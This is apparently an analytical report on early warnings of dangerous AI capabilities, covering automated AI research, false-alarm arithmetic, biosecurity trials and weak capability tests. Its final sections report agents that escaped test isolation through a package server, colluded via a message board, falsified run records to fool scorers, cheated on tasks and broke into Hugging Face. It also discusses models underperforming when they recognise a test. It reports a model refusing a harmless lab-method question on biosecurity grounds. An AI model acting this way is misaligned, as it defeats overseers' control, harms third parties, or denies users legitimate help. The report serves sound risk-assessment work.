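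*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, April 2025), which followed a two-day workshop with 20 participants, proposed two thresholds along this path. A company reaches the first when it would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by dismissing half of its software engineers and researchers. The second comes when agents could improve enough within about a year to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They would have to do so with less than 100 times the computing power that frontier developers use for training, and with help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills.

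For the first threshold, they suggested tracking how much code the agents write, whether agents can do work that takes a person weeks, and how helpful staff find them. For the second, they listed some evidence to collect, such as controlled trials of how much agents help employees, but declined to name a specific metric. They doubted that anyone could say in advance how to tell a lasting acceleration from one about to level off. They called both thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", and gave no values that anyone could later use to check the sequence.

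Developers have since published their own numbers. The business magazine Inc. Russia lists several of those the Institute collected in November 2026. Anthropic published the figure for code in June.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80% in May 2026 |
| Share of Anthropic's research in which Claude did most of the work, under human supervision | Under 1% in February 2026 | 26% in August 2026 |
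| Agent work that an OpenAI researcher directs each day | About half a working day at the start of 2026 | Nearly six eight-hour days |

The order fits the expected one. AI was writing a large share of the code before it led much of the research, and Anthropic had found no development that ran without people. The second row also shows how fast a stage can pass. If the odds of Claude leading a piece of research (the share it leads divided by the share it doesn't) kept growing at the same rate for another six months, Claude's share would exceed 90 per cent by February 2027. This is not a forecast, since it rests on two points and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. But at that rate, a company that planned to respond at 50 per cent would have less than four months before the share reached 90 per cent.

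AI can do a large share of the work without making research much faster. Suppose that coding takes up half of a research project and AI makes it 50 times faster. The project then takes 51 per cent as long as before. Even if the coding took no time, the project would only go twice as fast, because the other half would take as long as before. Anthropic also measures how much its models can speed up a fixed program that trains a small language model, and the same limit applies there. A model could make that program run dozens of times faster while the company still waited for experiments to finish, or for people to decide what the results meant.

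This helps to explain why Anthropic, in assessments earlier in 2026, found no sustained twofold acceleration of its progress even as Claude took over most of the coding. That finding may now be out of date, because METR estimated in October that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before. The German blog ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026) attributes this to the use of AI in research, but the year-on-year comparison also reflects extra staff and chips. The estimate puts Anthropic close to its twofold test but doesn't settle whether the company has met it. Anthropic's test, like OpenAI's fivefold test, takes time to confirm.

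OpenAI has gone further and rated one of its own models High for AI self-improvement. None of the GPT-5.6 models reached that level in July. The newsletter thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the finding in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, that GPT-6.2 Astra is the company's "first externally released model" to meet the threshold. That wording leaves open the possibility that a model OpenAI used only internally met it earlier. The High rating came just over four months after the GPT-5.6 ratings. OpenAI has not announced that any model has reached Critical, which would mean full automation or a sustained fivefold speed-up.

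OpenAI's High level can be compared roughly with the first threshold that Clymer and colleagues proposed. A High model gives each researcher as much help as an extra mid-career engineer would. If those engineers were as productive as the researchers, they would double the company's workforce. Removing the agents would then halve output, as would dismissing half of the researchers along with the agents they direct. By this crude measure, OpenAI was close to the first threshold 19 months after the workshop's proposal. Clymer and colleagues had warned that most of the necessary safety practices need more than two years of preparation, so a developer that began when the paper appeared would still have been preparing most of these.

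### The Institute's letter of November 2026

On 29 November 2026 the Institute's directors wrote to Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, about these trends, and the government published the letter the next day. Their letter, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), drew on the Institute's tests and on data from companies and independent researchers. Their main judgement, which Burnham read to a parliamentary committee, was that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they remained "highly uncertain".

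The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that they also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. The newspaper attributes the claim that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" to the letter, while WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* attributes it to Burnham.

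De Zoete and Burnikell thought a considerable acceleration could come as early as 2027, but they didn't claim to know when it would come or how large it would be. Shortages of computing power or new training data could slow progress, as could models' difficulty interpreting ambiguous results on their own. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, adds that people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

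They were also worried about partial automation of AI research. If agents write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to rely on other AI systems to do the checking, and mistakes those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. According to ai-monitor, around 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform. On this argument, some of the harm can begin during partial automation, which a developer following the usual sequence might treat as a warning of something worse.

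The hardest case for staged warnings is the final step, recursive self-improvement. According to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relays a report by Politico, the directors wrote that signs of it might appear only after it had begun. If they are right, developments such as agents that write code are precursors only in a loose sense, because none would show an observer that recursive self-improvement was about to begin. Outsiders would have even less notice, because companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them.

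Sceptics doubt that the loop will have much effect. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues accept that rapid progress towards fully automated AI research has empirical support, but find it less clear how much automation will accelerate capabilities or create severe risks. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that experts at a workshop in July 2025, well before the 2026 figures appeared, disagreed on how far automation could go. Estimates of the resulting speed-up also vary widely. Transformer cites interviews with AI researchers that suggest a factor of two to 20, and a researcher who thinks a thousandfold leap in capabilities within a year is possible. METR's estimate for Anthropic is at the bottom of the two-to-20 range, and would fit either the early part of a steep rise or a modest gain that is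 nearly complete.

Better indicators might help to tell these apart. OpenAI has published figures on improvements in its models' perplexity, and thezvi reports in *AI #196* that the company proposes to use this measure to pace development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text after its initial training, so lower is better. It is easy to record and would reveal an acceleration whatever the cause. But it would miss gains from later training and better tools, which have driven much of the recent progress on long tasks. Spending is another candidate. Inc. Russia reports that in September the agents' work at OpenAI, valued at the prices the company charges customers, cost about twice as much as its researchers' pay, excluding shares. An auditor could check that figure more easily than a claim that AI "led" a project, although heavy spending doesn't prove that the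 work was useful.

Even with good measurements, somebody would have to decide where routine development ends. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* takes up that question, and Fist and colleagues recommend specifying thresholds for severe risk now, in case slowing development becomes necessary. In late 2026, researchers were still working out where to draw the line, while two of the leading developers were already close to it by their own or METR's measures.

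### What the order is worth

| Domain | Stages in the expected order | Time between them | Written down beforehand? | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, simulated attack | Half the steps on average, then complete runs | A few months | Yes, in the design of the test | The Institute |
| Cyber, company ratings | High, then Critical | About seven months | Yes, in April 2025 | OpenAI |
| Self-replication | High component scores; real-world replication not established | Unknown | The parts, but not the order in which models learned them | The Institute |
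| Automated AI research | Coding, then supervised research; full automation not reached | Months | In outline, without values | Developers, with METR's estimate for one of them |

Partial success came before full success wherever testers have seen both. That counts against the strongest sceptical claim, that dangerous capabilities will arrive with no outward sign. The simulated attack is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any model that finishes a 32-step attack must do most of the steps. It is still informative because one model got halfway before a later one finished, when developers could have gone straight from models that failed near the beginning to one that completed the attack.

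General improvement could also explain the order. If models are getting better at almost everything, they will pass easy tests before hard ones in any field, whether or not one skill depends on another. The Institute's figures for ordinary software work show a similar climb, from under 5 per cent to over 40 per cent on tasks that take a person an hour. Someone who had watched only that number might have expected progress in cyber attack and self-replication too. To show that specialised precursors are worth the extra effort, researchers would have to record forecasts from both general and specialised indicators and see which came closer to the date the dangerous capability arrived.

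Even when models improve generally, they can reach dangerous capability levels in one domain before another. OpenAI rated a model Critical in cyber more than two months before it rated a released model even High for self-improvement. A government that had expected automated research to come first, and then to speed up everything else, would have been monitoring the wrong domain for the earliest warning.

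The weakest part of the evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the levels, ran most of the tests and announced the results. A company that rates its own model High or Critical accepts extra costs and restrictions, which makes the rating more believable, although a reputation for powerful models is also good for business. A company's statement that its model has not reached a level deserves less trust, because the company benefits directly from saying so. The Institute's tests offer an independent check on cyber attack. For automated research, the one outside estimate of Anthropic's speed-up rests on internal company data that outsiders can't easily check, and the Institute relied heavily on developers' own figures about themselves.

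## How many false alarms should be expected, and what do they cost?

Most warnings of a rare danger are false, even if the indicator is good, as the forecasts of mass killing showed. Suppose testers apply an indicator to 1,000 models, and it flags 90 per cent of those that have a dangerous capability and 20 per cent of those that don't.

| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 100 | 10 |
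| Dangerous models flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Harmless models flagged | 180 | 198 |
| Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | 33% | 4% |

The general formula is Bayes' rule:

chance of danger after a warning = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Here b is the base rate, s is the share of dangerous models that the indicator flags, and f is the share of harmless models that it flags. The indicator is equally good in both columns, and only the base rate differs. The indicator's noise-to-signal ratio, the measure economists use for currency crises, is 0.22, which is very good. Nobody knows the base rate for a capability that no model has yet shown.

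The base rate should also rise as AI improves. An indicator whose warnings are right 4 per cent of the time today may be right a third of the time in two years without any change to the test, so early false alarms don't show that the indicator is bad. But a test can also become so easy that every new model passes it, harmless or not. Then s and f are both 100 per cent, and a warning doesn't change the estimated chance of danger.

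Requiring two indicators to agree makes a warning much more reliable if the indicators are independent. If each flags 90 per cent of dangerous models and 20 per cent of safe ones, each warning multiplies the odds of danger by 4.5. With a base rate of 10 per cent, the first warning raises the odds from 1:9 to 1:2, a 33 per cent chance of danger, and the second raises the chance to 69 per cent. However, requiring both warnings misses more dangerous models, because the two indicators together flag only 81 per cent of them, compared with 90 per cent for one indicator alone.

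AI indicators are seldom independent, because they tend to rise together with general capability. A harmless model that does well on a hard virology exam will probably also do well on a test of laboratory planning. Many benchmark scores "appear highly correlated across different domains" (METR, 2026). Suppose that, after a warning from the first indicator, the second has an 80 per cent chance of flagging a harmless model, instead of 20, and a 98 per cent chance of flagging a dangerous one. Two warnings then raise the chance of danger to only 38 per cent, hardly more than one warning did. A second indicator is most useful when it can go wrong for different reasons from the first, as when one is a written exam and the other is a laboratory trial with human participants.

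### When a doubtful warning is worth acting on

A warning that is probably false can still justify action. Let p be the probability of harm in the period if nobody acts, L the loss it would cause, A the part of that loss that acting would avoid, and C the cost of acting. Doing nothing costs p × L on average. Acting costs C + p × (L − A). Acting is therefore cheaper when

p × A > C, or p > C / A.

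Suppose a disaster would cost $10 billion, and safeguards costing $100 million would prevent half of that loss. The developer should act if the probability of harm is above 2 per cent. At a base rate of 1 per cent, it shouldn't act without a warning. A warning raises the probability to about 4 per cent, so it should then act, even though there will be about 22 false alarms for each real one. For each real alarm, it would spend a total of $2.3 billion on safeguards to avoid a loss of $5 billion.

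If the safeguards cost $500 million, the probability has to exceed 10 per cent to justify them. One warning wouldn't raise it that far. Two independent warnings would raise it to 17 per cent, but two that overlap as much as those in the example above would raise it to only 5 per cent. A developer that wrongly assumed the overlapping warnings were independent would spend $500 million when the probability was too low to justify it.

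These examples assume that a dangerous capability always leads to harm, but in biology it may do so very rarely. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* calls successful biological attacks "exceedingly rare" and quotes the researcher David Manheim's explanation that most people don't want to commit terrorism. If only one dangerous capability in ten leads to an attack within the period, a 4 per cent chance of the capability becomes a 0.4 per cent chance of harm, and even the $100 million safeguards fail the test. But Transformer also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who fears that if killing millions of people became easy, somebody would eventually do it. A loss of that size would justify the safeguards even at a probability far below 1 per cent.

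People who accept the same test result can still disagree completely about what to do, and much of the dispute over AI and biological weapons is of this kind. A better indicator wouldn't settle the dispute, because it can't measure how many people want to carry out an attack.

### The biology alarms of 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the stricter set of protections in its policy at the time, although it had not determined that the model needed them. Its previous model had not needed them, but Opus 4 did clearly better on the key tests, and Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for the higher standard. The company later said it was worried that the model might help people with basic STEM backgrounds who tried to develop weapons. It added classifiers, programs that monitor questions and answers in real time and block a narrow range of material about chemical,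 biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also added more than 100 security controls to make the model's weights harder to steal. Anthropic might remove the protections if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold for them.

OpenAI took a similar step in July. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Google also increased its precautions that year, and all three companies could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons.

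Written tests were an important part of the evidence. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about why experiments go wrong. Leading experts averaged 22 per cent on the parts they took, and METR reports that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on questions in their own specialities.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Its table lists no comparable trial for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or three other developers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) calls the uplift in Anthropic's trials notable and says that it contributed to the ASL-3 decision, but also criticises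 such studies for having so few participants. In a group of ten, one unusually good plan can change the average a lot, and even a good written plan is far from a working weapon.

### What the laboratory trial found

A much larger experiment began a month after the release of Opus 4. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly divided 153 people with almost no laboratory experience into two groups (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. For eight weeks, participants worked alone in a real laboratory, with goals but no instructions, on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

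| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The groups did not differ significantly on the whole sequence or on any single task. The researchers afterwards pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a moderate handicap and a large benefit. Still, the people with AI generally got further. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it, and those with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

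The result surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks, against 12 per cent of the others. Their forecast was far too high, and METR reports that several people then lowered their estimates of the current risk. This is one of the few cases in the debate where people expressed an alarm as a numerical forecast and could check it a few months later.

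But a trial in which nine people succeed can't rule out much. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, points out in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that one or two lucky participants could have swung the result. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial would have had a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising completion from about 7 to 12 per cent, and a 73 per cent chance if AI had tripled the odds, raising completion to about 17 per cent.

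Bayes' rule shows how much such a null result should reassure us. Suppose the written tests had left a one-in-three chance that AI tripled a novice's odds and a two-in-three chance that it had no effect. The trial would miss a tripling 27 per cent of the time, and would correctly find no effect 95 per cent of the time if there was none. The null result then lowers the probability of a tripling from 33 to 12 per cent. If the feared effect was only a doubling, its probability falls from 33 to 25 per cent. The null result is therefore useful evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one. Under the cost-loss rule, even a 12 per cent chance could be high enough to justify keeping the safeguards.

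The trial may also overstate a real attacker's chances in some ways and understate them in others. A real attacker would have to obtain equipment and materials and combine the tasks into one project, but the trial required neither. But 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, which could have helped a model find mistakes, and an attacker might have months to learn how to use AI well. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate.

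In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera bases the sceptics' case on the number of steps involved. If seven steps each have a 50 per cent chance of working, the chance that all of them work is below 1 per cent, and she argues that help with some of them will leave the total extremely low. Her arithmetic is right, but improvements also multiply across steps. If AI raised the chance of success at every step from 50 to 70 per cent, the total would rise from 0.8 to 8 per cent. If it did so for only three of the seven, the total would be about 2 per cent. Most attempts would still fail in either case, so a sceptic could fairly call the danger low, while a government worried about many attempts could fairly call the increase large.

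### Were the alarms false, or early?

In November 2026 a second look at the trial's records gave some support to "early". *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports an analysis of the AI group's conversations and notebooks by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the think-tank RAND. The original analysis had counted 56 people as requesting the right DNA fragments for the assembly task, of whom 12 made the right products. That made poor manual skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong fragments, and the notebooks showed which ones they used. Only 29 had ended up with both the right fragments and the right method.

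The success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 12 in 29, or 41 per cent. If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and then done equally well, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too optimistic, since people who chose the right fragments may also have been better at the hands-on work. Still, choosing fragments is a problem a computer can solve, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift, but nobody appears to have published one.

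Developers' own judgements have moved the same way. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1, the level for known weapons. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2, the level for novel weapons, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". According to an outside review by MCNAIR, by September Anthropic was treating several Claude models as able to give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with known weapons.

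These statements are weaker evidence about novices than they seem. Treating a model as CB-1 can itself be a precaution, as it was in the 2025 decision. The strongest statement is about people who already have resources, whereas the 2025 alarm was about people with very few. Anthropic judged that a smaller model, Sonnet 5, gave limited uplift to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons, but was less sure about experts. MCNAIR asked the company to run more tests with human participants, which could settle the question of uplift to novices.

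The alarms were probably early, as far as anyone can tell. None of the companies stated a period within which its alarm should come true, so the alarms can still be read as either false or correct. If the period had ended in December 2025, they would look false, because the trial found that models of that generation didn't help novices much in the laboratory. If it had ended a year later, Anthropic would probably claim its alarm was correct.

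Nobody can produce a false-alarm rate for warnings like these, partly because they have no deadline and partly because successful prevention looks like a false alarm. A hospital alarm can look false in the same way when staff treat the patient in time. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own. That could mean that the danger was never there, that safeguards worked, or that the attempt hasn't happened yet. Capability trials partly avoid this problem because they measure what people can do with the safeguards removed. But developers have no equivalent of Howe's blocked runs, in which the skill could never appear.

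A "cannot rule out" standard also produces false alarms by design. A company that must be 95 per cent sure that a model is safe has to add safeguards to one with a 6 per cent chance of being dangerous. Across 20 such models, about 19 of the alarms would be false, and the policy would have worked as intended. Critics who count those 19 as mistakes are objecting to the 95 per cent standard. They may be right to object, but improving the tests would not resolve their objection.

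It is unclear even what counts as one alarm, since Anthropic's precaution of May 2025 could be one continuing alarm or a new alarm for each model it has covered. A developer could remove most of these difficulties by recording, when it adds the safeguards, what result it expects from a human trial and by what date. Forecasters did roughly this before the 2025 laboratory trial, and their forecasts were informative mainly because they turned out to be wrong.

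### Who pays for the precaution

Safeguards also raise false alarms when they screen individual requests, and the base rate of dangerous requests is much lower still. Suppose 10 in every million biology questions come from would-be attackers, and a filter blocks 95 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It would then block about 1,000 harmless questions for each dangerous one.

bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), by a biology researcher, gives an example. A colleague wanted to know how a common laboratory method removes human DNA from patient samples, so that a clinic can identify the microbes in them. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Its predecessor, Opus 5, answered and earned 75 per cent from the colleague, who is an expert in the subject. Two models whose weights anyone can download earned 85 per cent, one of them for five cents.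 This was one question with one judge, who had also written it, so it can't show how often such refusals happen. But Anthropic admits the general problem. When it announced Claude Fable 5, Anthropic called the model's safeguards "still stricter than would be ideal" and acknowledged that they sometimes block harmless requests.

The example also shows how the benefit of a precaution can shrink. If researchers can switch to an unguarded model that answers equally well, attackers can too. If half of the attackers did so, the safeguards in the earlier example would avoid a loss of $2.5 billion instead of $5 billion. The probability of harm needed to justify them would double to 4 per cent, which a single warning at a base rate of 1 per cent would only just reach. The calculation changes if the downloadable models are much less capable at the dangerous tasks, but asking about a routine laboratory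 method can't show whether they are.

METR's account of the trial distinguishes when to start building safeguards from when to switch them on. Building costs money but doesn't inconvenience users, so the cost-loss rule allows a lower trigger for it. It also takes months, and developers who start early can use the time to reduce the number of harmless questions they block. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its May 2025 decision, saying it wanted to develop and refine the protections before it needed them. On this view, an early alarm can make later alarms less disruptive to users. The argument is strongest for a company that uses the time to improve its filters, and the refusals of 2026 suggest that they still needed much improvement.

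### Crying wolf

False alarms may also lead people to ignore later warnings. American tornado warnings are the best case for studying this, because about three-quarters of them are false and officials record both the warnings and tornado deaths.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, by the economists Kevin Simmons and Dan Sutter, compares tornado casualties in different parts of the United States from 1986 to 2004. It estimates that raising an area's false-alarm ratio by one standard deviation, a fairly ordinary difference between areas, increases expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent and injuries by 14 to 32 per cent. The estimates control for other influences, such as the tornado's strength and the length of the warning.

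A tornado struck Joplin, Missouri, in 2011. Schneier (2012), in *The Problem of False Alarms*, quotes a writer's claim that too many sirens had trained people there "to NOT act" when they heard one. Sirens in Joplin and elsewhere often sounded across a whole county for a warning that covered a small part of it.

Survey results differ. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed about 4,000 people in the south-eastern states on how they had responded to tornado warnings, and compared their answers with their counties' false-alarm records. The share of a county's warnings that were false alarms didn't predict whether people took shelter or made other preparations. People had little idea what that share was, and generally thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Those who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to protect themselves.

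Experiments haven't settled whether false alarms make people less likely to act on warnings. One early experiment found that people respond to an alarm roughly in proportion to how likely they think it is to be real, which suggests that false alarms would weaken their response. In a later experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn, lowering the share of false alarms didn't significantly change whether people followed warnings about winter weather. Lim and colleagues review both experiments, along with a survey in which false alarms and missed tornadoes each reduced trust in the National Weather Service. A forecaster who issues fewer warnings to avoid false alarms can therefore still lose trust by missing more tornadoes.

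It is hard to see how the false-alarm ratio could affect deaths if people don't know it. Areas with many false alarms may differ in ways that Simmons and Sutter couldn't measure. Or the surveys may be misleading, since people don't always report accurately what they did in an emergency, and the surveys leave out those who died. The effect is probably real in some places but smaller than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests.

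The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that American forecasters responded by raising their threshold for issuing a warning. This reduced false alarms, but forecasters missed more tornadoes and gave people less time. Simmons saw merit in the change, but he and Sutter had found in their own study that false alarms and warning time affected casualties about equally. They concluded that trading one kind of error for the other wouldn't save lives and that only better forecasting would.

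Hospitals have a more constant version of the problem, known as alarm fatigue. Bedside monitors sound so often for harmless reasons that staff can become slow to respond or turn the alarms down. Warnings about AI capabilities come a few times a year, so repetition is less of a worry than who receives them. Unlike tornado warnings, which go to millions of people who don't keep track of false alarms, AI warnings go to a small number of executives, officials and journalists who may remember each one. In the usual account of Israel in 1973, the false alarm in May did its damage among a similarly small group.

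The earlier example, in which acting on a warning costs $100 million and avoids a $5 billion loss if the danger is real, gives a rough estimate of this cost. Suppose one false alarm makes people 5 per cent less likely to act on the next warning, which has a 4 per cent chance of being right. The expected loss is 0.05 × 0.04 × $5 billion, or $10 million, a tenth of the cost of the safeguards. If people became 50 per cent less likely to act, the expected loss would be $100 million, equal to the cost of the safeguards. Fear of crying wolf is therefore a good reason to hold back only if the effect is large or lasts through many later warnings.

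Stating a probability could reduce the damage from false alarms. Lim and colleagues cite an argument that a yes-or-no warning has a built-in assumption about how many false alarms people will tolerate, whereas a probability lets them decide. A company that announced a 10 per cent chance of serious uplift to novices would also be harder to mock when a trial found none, though over a long series of such announcements, serious uplift would have to occur about one time in ten for the forecasts to be accurate.

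### GPT-2 and the Lemoine effect

In February 2019, OpenAI gave a well-known warning that many people took for a false alarm. It announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. Critics accused the company of exaggerating the danger to get attention. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

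The alarm was false over those nine months, and holding the model back turned out to be unnecessary. OpenAI's supporters can call the alarm early, because machine-written spam and impersonation became common later, with much more capable models. But almost any alarm can be defended that way without a deadline. The staged release had few drawbacks, and it gave researchers some time to study the model.

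*The Lemoine Effect*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that early alarms do lasting harm. It is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whose claim that the company's LaMDA model was sentient drew ridicule. It argues that the most easily alarmed person is the first to raise any alarm about AI, and does so too early. Others rightly dismiss the alarm, given the technology of the time, but people learn to treat the concern as foolish, which makes the alarm hard to raise again when the technology improves. It lists examples of signs that people once expected to be taken seriously, including models that deceived their testers and one that tried to change its own code to get more time for a task.

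The mechanism is plausible, and consciousness may be a good example of it, but the claim is too strong if applied to all alarms. The mockery of 2019 didn't stop OpenAI from taking precautions over biology six years later. Anthropic kept strict biology safeguards on its newest models even after a randomised trial had found little benefit to novices. Both companies had their own reasons, including policies that committed them in advance, so these cases are weak evidence of how governments or the public would react.

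Developers could partly counter the Lemoine effect, which depends on the most excitable observer speaking first, by publishing the trigger before testing the model. The test result then determines when the alarm sounds, and critics have to dispute the threshold rather than the temperament of whoever raised the alarm. A "cannot rule out" trigger offers less protection, because the most cautious reviewer can set it off with a doubt that nobody can answer.

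## When do capability tests miss a build-up, and can incidents fill the gap?

A published trigger is useful only if the test detects the capability. A model can become more dangerous without its test score rising if the testers fail to elicit its full capability, the test has no harder tasks left, or the model recognises that it is being tested. The first visible sign may then be something the model does. In the summer of 2026, AI agents did several things that nobody had asked for.

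### When testers get too little out of a model

The clearest measured case of weak elicitation is an old one, in which GPT-4 Turbo's score on a set of software flaws rose from 5 to 71 per cent once researchers gave it better tools. With a warning threshold of 50 per cent, the model would have triggered the warning only in the second test. Barnett and Thiergart conclude from such cases that a success proves a model can do at least that much, but that nobody has a principled way to tell whether a failure reflects the model's limits or the testers'.

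How much this matters depends on the danger. If the danger is misuse, testers only have to get more out of the model than criminals could. They have some advantages, such as access to versions without safety training, but lose most of them if somebody steals or publishes the model's weights. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not a government. If the danger is a model acting on its own, testers have to find every capability the model itself could use, which is much harder.

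A newer case involves many agents working together. In July 2026, during the cyber test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to share their results. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would give the others useful information, which an agent working alone would have no reason to do.

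A test that scores agents one at a time would therefore understate what an attacker could do with a thousand of them. Nobody has quantified the difference. Wijk and colleagues did not measure how much the sharing helped, and they acknowledge that some of it may have been a distraction.

### When the tasks run out

A test can't distinguish between two models that can both complete its hardest tasks. Of the 228 tasks METR uses to estimate time horizons, only five would take a skilled person 16 hours or more. If a model passes three of the five, its true success rate on tasks of that length could be from about 15 to 95 per cent. A developer with a danger threshold of 16 hours could not tell whether the model had reached it.

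Cheating makes the range even wider. METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. That gap is more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. Both ways of scoring are defensible, because a model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, but getting around the rules of a difficult test can also take considerable skill.

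A test can also stop measuring improvement well below 100 per cent. ExploitGym, the cyber test that OpenAI was running in July, has 898 tasks, each requiring an agent to exploit a particular software flaw. OpenAI found 198 that no model had ever solved. Some are probably impossible, because not every flaw allows an attack. If all 198 are impossible, the maximum score is 78 per cent, and a model that reached it would wrongly appear to have room to improve on the test.

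### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness makes a capability score misleading only if a model that recognises it is being tested then performs below its ability.

Suppose testers think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and their test detects the capability 90 per cent of the time when it is present. A low score reduces the chance to about 2 per cent. If a dangerous model would recognise the test half the time and underperform whenever it did, the test would detect the capability only 45 per cent of the time, and the same low score would leave a 12 per cent chance of danger. Repeating the test helps if the model recognises it on some runs and not on others. If the model can always recognise the test by some feature, further low scores add little evidence.

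In the July logs, agents showed a related behaviour by planning around how they expected a test to be scored. Wijk and colleagues used AI classifiers to search about 1,300 transcripts and found that at least 20 per cent of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their own run. Earlier estimates with looser criteria came to around half. In 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, agents had falsified some of the recorded actions. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' written reasoning was about getting an automated scorer to accept a cheat, so the tampering would have raised scores. A model that can reason about a scorer this way could also lower its score on purpose.

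These rates come only from agents that had joined an unauthorised message board, usually after getting an impossible task, so they don't apply to models in general.

Further training can sometimes make a model show an ability it is holding back. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this might work where people can supply examples of success, such as known software flaws. It can't work for attacks that no human has thought of, because there are no examples to train on.

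### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed a break-in to its systems, and five days later OpenAI announced that its own agents had carried it out.

OpenAI had been running ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an internal research model trained for persistence and teamwork. The internal model did most of the damage. The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another, but they could fetch software packages from a shared server, and they used that server to reach both. OpenAI gives the following sequence in its technical report.

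| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What OpenAI noticed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | During training, tried to reach the internet through the package server and left notes there for other agents | Nothing reported |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through a flaw in the server | Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the notes, and some forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Gained administrator rights over the server during ExploitGym | An alert on 27 June; staff traced it to the test and advised that the run need not stop |
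| 4 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | An alert on 5 July; staff found the intrusion, closed the flaws they knew of and restarted cyber tests on 7 July |
| 8–10 July | Started a new message board, got back onto the internet and found login details for Hugging Face | Nothing reported |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | An alert about OpenAI's own systems on 19 July; staff made the connection on 20 July |

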